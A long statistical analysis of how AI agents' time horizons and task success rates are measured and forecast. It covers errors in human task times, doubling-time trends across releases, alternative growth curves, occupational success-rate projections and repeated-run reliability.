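SIMEX treats the errors on different tasks as independent. Independent errors partly cancel out when there are many tasks, but an error common to all of them doesn't. The logistic curve depends only on the ratio t/h, so if every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too. Adding tasks wouldn't reduce this error, and the bootstrap wouldn't reveal it.

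ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in individual human times widened the confidence intervals for METR's horizons by only 14%. A systematic error in METR's data as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Moss treated the human times as known, and warned in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that this made his intervals too narrow.

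Several of METR's conventions affect all the human times in this way. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise average times by about 25%. Hiring the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would shorten the times. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But somebody who works for five hours without finishing has shown that the task can take more than five hours. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28–47%.

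This adjustment goes in the opposite direction from the SIMEX correction. If an analyst could simply multiply the two, the estimate for Opus 4.6 would be back at 10 to 11 hours. So the published figure isn't necessarily too high, even though most of METR's alternative analyses lowered the 50% horizon.

An error that changes all agents' horizons by the same factor matters little for ranking them, but one that grows with task length is worse. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look too short compared with easy ones. Testing this requires data that METR hasn't released.

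### When an agent solves nearly everything

To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent can do and some that it can't. The newsletter Understanding AI attributes the wide interval for Opus 4.6 to its having solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. If an agent solved every task on every run, the likelihood would keep rising as h increased, so the best-fitting horizon would be infinite.

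The estimate becomes unstable well before that. Suppose the 31 longest tasks all took 16 hours, and an analyst estimated the horizon using only these tasks and a slope of 0.84. An agent that solved 15 of them would have a horizon of 14.8 hours, and one that solved 16 would have a horizon of 17.3 hours. Solving 28 would give 228 hours, and solving 29 would give 386. One more solved task adds 2.5 hours in the middle of the range and almost 160 hours near the top, so a single broken task or lucky guess near the top could change the estimate by that much.

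METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) traces the problem to the original task set, in which most tasks took people eight hours or less. The second set raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but this was soon too few. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running record, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the second set. For an agent in this range, the lower limit of the interval is more informative than the estimate, because it depends more on tasks that the set contains.

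In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks with far longer estimated human times than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America. Horizons measured with these tasks aren't directly comparable with the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, because the new tasks may be easier or harder for agents than old tasks of the same length.

Errors in human times are also harder to reduce for longer tasks. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours would require 4,000 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded. Asking experts to estimate the times takes much less work, but if their estimates are all too high by the same factor, the estimated horizon will be too high by that factor as well.

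The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, which agents are further from mastering. Newsroom America reports that in one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Agents have plenty of room to improve on such tasks, but the results depend on who judges them, which adds a source of error that tasks scored by a program mostly avoid.

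## Extrapolating time horizons across releases

METR's standard forecast of future agents is based on a second fit, which relates each agent's 50% horizon, taken as a single data point, to the agent's release date.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The analyst uses least squares to fit a straight line to the base-2 logarithm of each leading agent's horizon against its release date. The slope is the number of doublings per day, and its reciprocal is the doubling time in days. The table shows four leading agents of 2025, with the horizons METR published in January 2026.

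| Agent | Days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% horizon | log₂ of horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 60 minutes | 5.91 |
| o3 | 51 | 121 minutes | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 214 minutes | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 320 minutes | 8.32 |

The fitted slope is 0.0083 doublings per day, which gives a doubling time of 1/0.0083 ≈ 120 days. Because the fit uses only four points, the usual regression formula gives a wide 95% interval for the doubling time, from 66 to 690 days.

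Kwa and colleagues fitted this kind of line to 12 leading agents released between 2019 and early 2025. They got a doubling time of 207 days, with a bootstrapped 95% interval from 166 to 240.

Long-range forecasts depend much more on the slope of the trend line than on its height. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one month of work (167 hours) is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. Models would reach it 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long. Even a tenfold error in level, such as Moss alleged for METR's 80% horizons, shifts the forecast by only 3.3 doublings.

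### Choosing the agents, the dates and the weights

Analysts usually fit the trend to leading agents only, because cheaper and smaller ones would pull it down. If an agent counts as leading when its measured horizon beats all earlier ones, the fit will include too many measurements that are high by chance. Suppose three developers release equally good agents at about the same time, and each measured horizon has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The highest of the three will be 0.42 doublings, or 34%, too high on average.

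A constant bias would raise the line without changing its slope. But the bias grows if more developers compete at the frontier or if measurements become noisier, and both have probably happened. If the true horizon doubled six times in two years while the number of rivals rose from one to three, the measured doubling time would be 3.7 months instead of 4.

A strict rule can also exclude an agent over a difference far smaller than the measurement error. *AGI Progress Journal*, a newsletter, notes that METR's figure for one newer coding agent was 390 minutes, just below GPT-5.2's 394. Including every developer's flagship, whatever its measured horizon, would avoid this problem, but the trend would then describe flagships rather than the best agent available. Some leading agents are also missing from the data. In May 2026, METR's running record listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as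 recent releases without a horizon, and included a warning not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable systems.

An earlier start date includes more agents but may mix in a period when progress was slower. If releases are evenly spaced, halving the period makes the standard error of the slope 2.8 times as large, because half as many agents cover half the time. Going from two years of data to six months makes it eight times as large. In February 2026, *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days from the previous six months. Extrapolating at that rate from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would have given a horizon of about 960 hours by late November.

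The analyst can also give more weight to agents with more precisely measured horizons. If the weights depended only on the widths of the confidence intervals, o3 would count about six times as much as Opus 4.6. That ratio is too large, because even a perfectly measured agent can lie above or below the trend. If agents' true horizons scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, o3 should count only about three times as much. Kwa and colleagues found that weighting hardly mattered, but none of their agents had an interval as wide as Opus 4.6's.

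### Errors that agents share

All the agents attempt the same tasks, so their errors are correlated, but ordinary regression treats the errors as independent. If METR happened to choose easy tasks, every horizon is too long. Kwa and colleagues therefore have more confidence in the slope than in any one agent's horizon.

This works only if the error is the same for old and new agents. Suppose an analyst compares five early agents with five recent ones, and the error in each horizon has a standard deviation of half a doubling.

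| How the errors are related | Standard error of the growth between the groups |
|---|---|
| All ten agents share one error | 0 |
| Every agent has its own error | 0.32 doublings |
| Early agents share one error, recent agents share another | 0.71 doublings |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since the horizons of early agents depend mostly on short tasks and those of recent agents on long tasks. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the horizons of all five 2025 agents in its comparison rose, while those of both versions of GPT-4 fell. The interval for a doubling time should account for this effect of task choice. The analyst can compute the interval by repeatedly drawing a set of task families, using the same set for every agent, and refitting the trend.

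Errors in human times affect the slope only if they change with task length. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, including those that shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. He could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which could affect the slope.

Kwa and colleagues found a likely example of such an error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 agents on METR's own tasks. Engineers had estimated how long the SWE-bench issues would take humans, and they underestimated the times for the easiest issues the most. That made the measured horizons of weak agents too short and the estimated growth too fast.

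### The doubling time from 2025 to 2026

Published doubling times have fallen from about seven months to under four, but not all of this drop is due to faster progress. The table gives doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where available. The February 2026 figures are METR's, as reported by *AGI Progress Journal*.

| Estimate | Agents since 2019 | Agents since 2023 | Agents since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
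| Kwa and colleagues | 207 (166–240) | – | – |
| METR, first set of tasks | 196 (162–223) | 165 (129–211) | 109 |
| METR, second set of tasks | 196 | 131 (107–161) | 89 |
| METR, February 2026 | 183 | 123 (100–149) | – |

The trend since 2019 hardly changes down the first column. METR ran none of the agents from before 2023 on the second set of tasks, so it combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later agents. The familiar change in doubling time from seven months to four comes mostly from moving to a column with a later start date.

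The fall in doubling time from 165 to 131 days between the second and third rows has a different cause. The two fits cover the same period and mostly the same agents, so most of the fall comes from the change of tasks. METR describes progress under the new tasks as 20% more rapid, but 20% is roughly the reduction in doubling time. The number of doublings per year rises by 26%.

Other estimates from this period are similar. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Moss's model, fitted to the second set of tasks, gave 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

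These differences look larger when expressed as yearly growth. A doubling time of 207 days multiplies the horizon by 3.4 each year, one of 131 days by 6.9, and one of 110 days by 10.

### The bend in 2024

The growth rate appears not to have been constant since 2019, based on the next table, so a single line over the whole period may not be the best choice. The table uses METR's second set of tasks, except for GPT-2's horizon, which comes from the first.

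| Period | Change in 50% horizon | Days | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 1,489 | 222 days |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.5 to 5 minutes | 426 | 830 days |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 5 to 60 minutes | 287 | 80 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 60 to 320 minutes | 273 | 113 days |

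Each row depends on only two measurements, so the individual doubling times are rough. With the older testing software, GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes instead of 5, which alone would change the doubling time of 830 days to about 550. The contrast between the first two rows and the last two is much too large to explain this way.

Kwa and colleagues saw an early sign of the change in o3, the last agent in their data, which was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). But only seven of their leading agents dated from 2024 or 2025, so they had little confidence in a separate trend for those years. When Moss later added METR's older agents to his data, he saw a kink that a single smooth curve fit poorly. He didn't fit a line with a break, because his models took too long to run.

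Part of the bend could come from the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, which an agent's horizon can cross with little improvement. This may explain why growth was fastest between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It doesn't explain why growth was slow before then, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were already in the flat region, or why horizons kept doubling about every four months after passing 30 minutes.

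A more likely cause, suggested by Kwa and colleagues, is that developers began using reinforcement learning to train AI models to carry out long sequences of actions. They thought this could keep speeding up growth or could be a one-time gain. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so there was no sign of a slowdown by then.

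The pace may have increased again since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate uses scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of time horizons. If time horizons had also grown twice as fast, doubling every 2.15 months instead of every 4.3, Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon would have become about 250 hours within a year. The longest horizon METR reported in November for a public AI model was 27 hours.

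### Checking the 2025 trend

In March 2025, the leading agent had a horizon of about one hour. The table shows the predicted horizon 20 months later, in November 2026, for different doubling times.

| Doubling time | Source of the doubling time | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Kwa and colleagues, agents since 2019 | 7 hours |
| 143 days | Kwa and colleagues, agents of 2024 | 19 hours |
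| 4.3 months | Moss | 25 hours |
| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues | 47 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months. Their own estimate of 3.6 months is shorter because it comes from a regression line fitted to all the agents, which needn't pass through the first and last.

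Moss's success here is only weak evidence for his trend. He already had the 2025 results when he estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, so only the 2026 results test it. From Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, doubling every seven months would give 17 hours a year later, and doubling every 4.3 months would give 37. The reported 27 hours is about halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. Opus 4.5's interval, from under three hours to about 12, is also wide enough that either prediction could be right.

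The change of tasks makes the comparison less certain still. METR's older tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 27-hour figure alone doesn't separate improvement in the agents from the effect of using tasks that happen to be easier or harder for their length. The previous change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. An effect of that size in either direction would put the comparable figure between about 17 and 42 hours, and the doubling time since March 2025 between 4.9 and 3.7 months. METR could measure the effect by running the same agents on both sets of tasks, as it did with 14 agents in January.

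Even with these caveats, the seven-month forecast was too low. The new tasks would have to inflate horizons almost fourfold for a true horizon of 7 hours to be measured as 27. The forecast was already too low on the old tasks, predicting about three hours for February 2026, when METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a lower limit of 5.3. A trend fitted to agents since 2023 is therefore a better starting point for forecasts over the next year or two than one fitted to all agents since 2019.

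A correct forecast of METR's horizon can still be a poor forecast of performance at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated 80% horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their companies. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, not from a METR measurement, so errors in the conversion contribute to the gap.

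A constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. Kwa and colleagues had found similar trends on the tidier and messier halves of their tasks, although agents did worse on the messier ones. Four months is too short to show whether the difference will persist, but if it does, METR's doubling time won't apply to such work.

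### Four growth curves

So far, the forecasts have assumed that the current doubling time will continue. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss compared this assumption with three others. With a constant doubling time, ability rises in a straight line over time and the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic curve lets the growth accelerate, a power law lets it accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off at a ceiling. The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years under each assumption.

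| Curve | Parameters for the trend | One month (95% interval) | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

All four fit about equally well. Small differences in curvature are hard to see over a short period, but their effects grow quickly afterwards. Suppose the growth rate rises steadily over two years, from one doubling every 5 months to one every 3.3. The horizon doubles six times, as it would with a constant four-month doubling time. The best straight line is never off by more than 0.2 doublings, or 15%, much less than the error in a typical agent's horizon. If the acceleration continues for another two years, the line's prediction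 will be too low by a factor of six.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data hardly moved his estimate of that date from his starting assumption. His power law favored accelerating growth, yet the saturating curve, which implies slowing growth, scored about as well. METR says it did not fit a curve with a ceiling because such a curve looks exponential before growth slows, so tiny changes in the data can move the ceiling enormously.

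The bend in 2024 is good evidence against a constant seven-month doubling time, but weaker evidence of continuing acceleration. A quadratic curve can approximate a line with one bend, so adding the older agents may make an accelerating curve fit better even if growth has been steady since 2024. With all of METR's agents included, the scores of Moss's four curves were even closer together. Several bends in the same direction would be better evidence that growth is still accelerating.

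The choice therefore depends on arguments from outside the data. Kwa and colleagues expect AI systems that do AI research to speed up growth, and limits on computing power to slow it. They also point out that an AI system able to do everything human experts can, at the required success rate, would have an infinite horizon. If developers ever build one, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. This argument doesn't establish when that would happen, so it can't justify any particular curve for the next two years.

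Moss's dates also depend on what counts as a month. He appears to mean a calendar month of about 720 hours, not the 167 working hours that Kwa and colleagues use. If the time horizon was five hours in November 2025 and doubles every 4.3 months, it reaches 167 hours in September 2027 and 720 hours in June 2028. Only the later date is close to his straight-line forecast.

Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that time horizons would reach one month, defined as 167 hours, in mid-2029. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, reaching 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings. That would happen in September 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in June 2028 at the old rate of seven months. Their central estimate therefore looks about a year too late even if growth slows to the old rate.

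### The trend line and the next agent

A forecast can be about the trend or about a particular agent, and the second is more uncertain. If n agents scatter around the line with standard deviation s, the standard error of the line at date x is

s · √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/S),

where x̄ is the average release date and S is the sum of squared distances from it. To predict one agent, the analyst adds 1 under the square root, because the agent will itself lie above or below the line.

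Suppose ten leading agents were released three months apart and s is half a doubling. The table gives the 95% intervals as factors in either direction.

| Date of forecast | Trend line | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months after the last release | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 24 months after the last release | 3.1 | 4.0 |

An agent's own scatter around the trend accounts for about two thirds of the variance in a forecast of the next release, but only a third in a forecast two years ahead, where uncertainty in the slope matters more. A better estimate of the slope would therefore improve a forecast of the next release only slightly.

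Some of the scatter is measurement error, which belongs in a forecast of the number METR will publish but not in a forecast of what the agent can actually do. The regression can't separate measurement error from the rest of the scatter, but the bootstrap intervals for individual agents give an idea of how large it is. Both columns also assume that growth continues in a straight line and that the errors are independent. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty about the one-month date comes from possible changes in the trend and from the difference between their tasks and real work, neither of which their interval includes.

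One surprising agent is therefore weak evidence that the trend has changed. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of 15 to 40 hours. By March, METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. But Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a 4.3-month doubling time implied a horizon of eight hours. The measured horizon was about 50% higher, which is well within the factor of 2.6 for one agent. The 27 hours reported in November, though on different tasks, is close to her original median.

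## Forecasting success rates and reliability for future agents

Someone with a backlog of eight-hour tasks can't use a forecast of next year's 50% horizon directly. They need to know how often next year's agent will succeed on eight-hour tasks, and whether it will keep succeeding when it repeats them. An analyst can forecast the success rate by fixing the task length and letting the logit of success rise steadily with release date:

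logit p = α + δR − β log₁₀ t.

Here R is the release date in years, t is the human time and δ is the yearly rise in the logit. The logarithm of t is base 10, so the logit falls by β each time the task gets ten times as long. Each year multiplies the odds of success by e^δ.

If all agents have the same slope, this forecast is equivalent to METR's trend line. With METR's shared slope of 0.84 (using natural logarithms), each doubling of the horizon raises the logit of the success rate by 0.58 at every task length. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, the logit rises by 1.6 a year. Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, has a predicted success rate of 28% on 16-hour tasks, and an agent on the same trend a year later would have a rate of 67%.

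### Ratings of more than 6,000 work tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) fitted this equation to a wide range of office and professional work. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept the tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 turned these into specific, self-contained assignments of about 150 words. Then 41 AI models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words.

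People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that an AI had written them. They also estimated how long each assignment would take a person. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager would accept it without edits. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

The average success rate was 60%. It fell to 49.7% when answers had to be at least as good as an average worker's, and to 27% when they had to be better. Task length made little difference. Each tenfold increase in human time lowered the logit of the success rate by only 0.27, which takes a success rate of 60% down to about 53%.

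For the trend over time, Mertens and colleagues used only the leading AI models of each period. With R in years since January 2023 and t in minutes, they got

logit p = 0.438 + 0.411R − 0.308 log₁₀ t.

| Human time | April 2024 | July 2025 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 67% | 77% | 96% |
| 1.5 hours | 59% | 70% | 94% |
| 24 hours | 49% | 62% | 91% |
| 120 hours | 44% | 57% | 89% |

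The logit rises by the same δ in every row, but the yearly gain in the success rate p is about δp(1 − p), which is 10 percentage points at 50% and less than 4 points at 90%. Mertens and colleagues' own forecast for 2030 is a success rate of 88% to 97%, depending on task length, or 78% to 91% if success requires an answer better than an average worker's.

The forecast can be roughly reproduced by hand. The trend for 1.5-hour tasks is summarized as a rise from 60% to 70% in 1.25 years. The logits of these rates are 0.41 and 0.85, so the logit rises by 0.44 / 1.25 ≈ 0.35 a year. Another 4.5 years at that rate brings it to 2.44 by early 2030, which is a success rate of 92%. The table's 94% is slightly higher because the logit rises faster in the full fit.

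High reliability takes much longer to reach. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. On this trend, agents would reach 95% success on 1.5-hour tasks in mid-2030 and 98% in late 2032.

### Fast doubling with slow gains

The doubling time of the horizon follows from the same equation. Doubling the task length lowers the logit by 0.308 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.093, and the yearly rise of 0.411 makes up for this in 0.093 / 0.411 ≈ 0.226 years, or 2.7 months. (The rounder figures, 0.27 and 0.35, give 2.8 months.)

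This doubling time is shorter than any of METR's in the previous section, yet success on 1.5-hour tasks rose by only about ten percentage points in 15 months. The doubling time is short because longer tasks are only slightly harder, so a small improvement lets agents reach the same success rate on much longer tasks. With a slope as steep as METR's, about 1.9 per tenfold increase in length, the same yearly rise would give a doubling time of 17 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

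The horizon is not a useful summary when the slope is this shallow. The fitted equation gives the leading AI models of July 2025 a 50% horizon of about 950 hours and an 80% horizon of less than two minutes, both outside the range of most of the data. By January 2030, the 50% horizon would be more than 100,000 years, even though one in 16 answers to a 1.5-hour task would still fail.

Horizon and failure rate can lead to opposite conclusions about where progress is faster. The horizon for answers better than an average worker's doubles every 1.6 months, faster than for answers that are merely acceptable. But the failure rate at this higher standard takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years for acceptable answers.

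### The gap between these curves and METR's

When Mertens and colleagues fitted their equation to Kwa and colleagues' data, they got a slope of 1.08, four times the 0.27 from their own data. This slope is lower than the 1.9 from METR's fits, probably because they fitted one curve to strong and weak agents together, which flattens it. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks only lowered the slope to 0.99. Fitting a separate curve to each AI model in their own data didn't produce steep curves either. They found no significant effect of task length in about half of the 22 occupation groups they studied.

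They think the most likely explanation is the kind of work, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and many of theirs are open-ended. METR mentions a similar puzzle in software. The price of a freelance programming job should reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found that price didn't correlate with success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of such jobs.

Errors in the raters' time estimates could also flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues dismiss this explanation because reducing the slope from 1.08 to 0.27 would require estimates to be off by a median factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. But their simulation treated the recorded times as exact and added errors to them. The recorded times already contain the raters' errors, so the true times must be less spread out, and smaller errors are enough to flatten the curve.

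By a rough calculation, a median error of only a factor of 2.4 in the recorded times would reduce the slope to a quarter of its true value. The middle 80% of the recorded times run from 30 minutes to 25 hours, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 in their natural logarithms. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent of the true times, in which case they reduce the slope by the same fraction as their share of the variance in the logarithms of the recorded times.

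The experts who estimated times for METR had a median error of about a factor of two. If the raters were equally accurate, the true slope for leading AI models would be about 0.58 instead of 0.31, and the doubling time would be five months instead of 2.7. The forecast success rates would still hold for tasks whose lengths were estimated the same way.

The format of the assignments may have flattened the curve further. Every prompt had about 150 words and every answer at most 700, whether the work would take a person an hour or a week. GPT-5 may have reduced long tasks to the part that fits into a short answer, which would make them easier. Mertens and colleagues, however, argue that the limit on answers should hurt long tasks most and so make the curve steeper.

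### How certain the 2030 forecast is

The standard error of the yearly rise, 0.020, is too small for forecasting because it accounts for differences between raters but not for how far each AI model may lie above or below the trend. If 15 leading AI models, released evenly over 2.2 years, scattered around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the logit (about four percentage points), the standard error would be about 0.08. The 95% interval for 1.5-hour tasks in January 2030 would then run from 88% to 97%.

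The choice of curve matters less. Mertens and colleagues got similar forecasts from a complementary log-log curve, which comes from the survival models described earlier. In the hand calculation, that curve gives 91% instead of 92%, and a curve based on the normal distribution gives 93%.

Mistakes by the raters could matter more, because all these curves assume that success can approach 100%. Suppose raters reject 15% of good answers and accept 15% of bad ones. They would accept only 85% of answers even if every answer were good. If acceptance rose from 60% to 70%, the share of good answers would have risen from 64% to 79%, or by 0.57 a year in the logit. At that rate, 98% of answers would be good by early 2030, but raters would accept only 84%. One could check for such a ceiling by having people in the same occupations write some of the answers and seeing how often the raters accept those.

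Mertens and colleagues describe their forecast as an upper bound, since growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow down. This is their judgement rather than a result of their survey. They also stress that they measured what AI models can do with complete instructions, which excludes work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. Employers may also be slow to adopt AI for tasks it can do.

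All the AI models in the study were released in August 2025 or earlier, so readers can already test the forecast against newer ones. For a leading AI model released in December 2026, the equation predicts an 81% success rate on 1.5-hour tasks.

### Different rates on different tasks

The yearly rise of 0.41 applies to these assignments and can be badly wrong for others. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as 3D models, animations and data analyses. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project. An agent succeeds if its work is at least as good as the professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

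When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, according to Scale Labs, which helped build the index. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a success rate of 41.3%. The logit of the success rate rose from −3.66 to −0.35 in just over a year, or about 3.2 a year. Applying Mertens and colleagues' rate to the 2.5% would have given a forecast of less than 4% for November 2026.

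To compare the rates, the table shows how each would change a 60% success rate over one year. METR's rates assume its shared slope.

| Tasks | Yearly rise in the logit | Success rate a year after 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues' assignments | 0.41 | 69% |
| METR's tasks, horizon doubling every 207 days | 1.0 | 81% |
| METR's tasks, horizon doubling every 3.6 months | 1.9 | 91% |
| Remote Labor Index | 3.2 | 97% |

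The last rate is imprecise, because 2.5% of 240 projects is only six projects. Chance variation in the two results alone gives a 95% interval of about 2.4 to 4.0 a year. The rate also depends on a single agent. The other three agents in Anthropic's table scored between 17.9% and 21.3%, and using the best of them would give a rate of 2.3 a year.

Some of the improvement came from better software and larger budgets. In July 2026, the best result was 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that, for that round, the testers had added a second AI agent that criticized the work like a demanding client and sent it back for revision. The leading agent could also spend up to $150 per project, while its rivals could spend $50, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. These gains are real because an agent includes its software,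 but developers can't repeat the step of adding a critic for the first time. Running last year's AI models with the new software would show how much of the rise came from the software.

Grading can also introduce error. 新智元 reports that AI graders calibrated on older agents overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. Switching from human to AI graders partway through a series of measurements could therefore create a false trend.

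The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference between the rates. METR says that benchmark developers, including itself, mostly create tasks that AI can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. Success on such tasks should rise quickly. Mertens and colleagues instead drew on a catalogue of existing work, much of which AI models could already do. Their data also end before the Remote Labor Index begins, so the rates cover different periods.

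The safest approach is to measure the yearly rise on the tasks one cares about, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose two agents released a year apart each attempt a different random sample of 100 tasks once, and both succeed on roughly 60%. The 95% interval for the yearly rise extends about 0.6 in either direction, which is wide enough to include the first two rates in the table. Using the same tasks for both agents would narrow the interval. On the Remote Labor Index, such a trend is also more useful than a horizon, because human time predicts success poorly there, according to 新智元.

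### Whether the slope stays constant

The yearly rise can be the same for all task lengths only if the slope is constant. Ududec finds it puzzling that METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same pace, since succeeding 80% of the time might seem much harder. A constant slope would explain this, because it would keep the ratio of the two horizons fixed.

Similar doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons are only weak evidence of a constant slope, because the slope can change a lot while the two doubling times stay close. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every four months for two years while METR's slope falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The 80% horizon would still double every 4.5 months, a difference that would be hard to detect, but the 99% horizon would double only every 6.2 months. Forecasts of very high reliability therefore depend much more on the assumption that the slope stays constant.

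Mertens and colleagues tested directly for a change in the slope and found none that was statistically significant. The slope became shallower by 0.027 a year, with a standard error of 0.031. Over 4.5 years, however, the 95% interval runs from 0.15 steeper to 0.40 shallower, a wide range for a slope of only about 0.3. Letting the slope drift at the estimated rate hardly affects their forecast for January 2030. The predicted success rate changes from 96% to 95% for six-minute tasks and from 89% to 91% for 120-hour tasks.

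The slope may also depend on the source of progress. Newer AI models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length, but large models outperformed small ones most on short tasks, so their curves were steeper (0.32 compared with 0.23). If future progress comes mainly from larger models, the slope might increase.

On METR's tasks, agents' curves have become somewhat flatter over successive releases, but the slope also depends on which tasks are used. In Zhao's fits, the slope is above 1 for 15 of 32 agents on the first set of tasks but only one of 20 on the second. An analyst looking for a trend in the slope should therefore compare agents on the same set.

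### Forecasting repeated success

To forecast how often an agent will succeed on every attempt, an analyst needs the future dispersion (rho) as well as the future mean (mu). Suppose the mean success rate rises from 0.6 to 0.9, which would take 4.4 years at Mertens and colleagues' rate but about seven months at the Remote Labor Index's. The beta-binomial formulas give the following results.

| Mean | Rho | Both of two runs succeed | All eight runs succeed | All eight runs fail |
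|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 48% | 29% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 41% | 11% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 86% | 76% | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 83% | 61% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 88% | 85% | 5.8% |

A forecast of pass^2 depends more on the forecast mean than on rho. As the mean rises to 0.9, pass^2 rises from 0.48 to 0.855 if rho stays at 0.5, and from 0.408 to 0.828 if rho stays at 0.2. At a mean of 0.9, switching between these values of rho changes pass^2 by less than three percentage points, whereas a three-point error in the mean changes it by about four.

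Rho matters much more for longer series of runs. At a mean success rate of 0.9, lowering rho from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the chance of eight successes in eight runs by 14 points. It also makes tasks that fail all eight times about 20 times rarer, which helps anyone who can check the results and try again.

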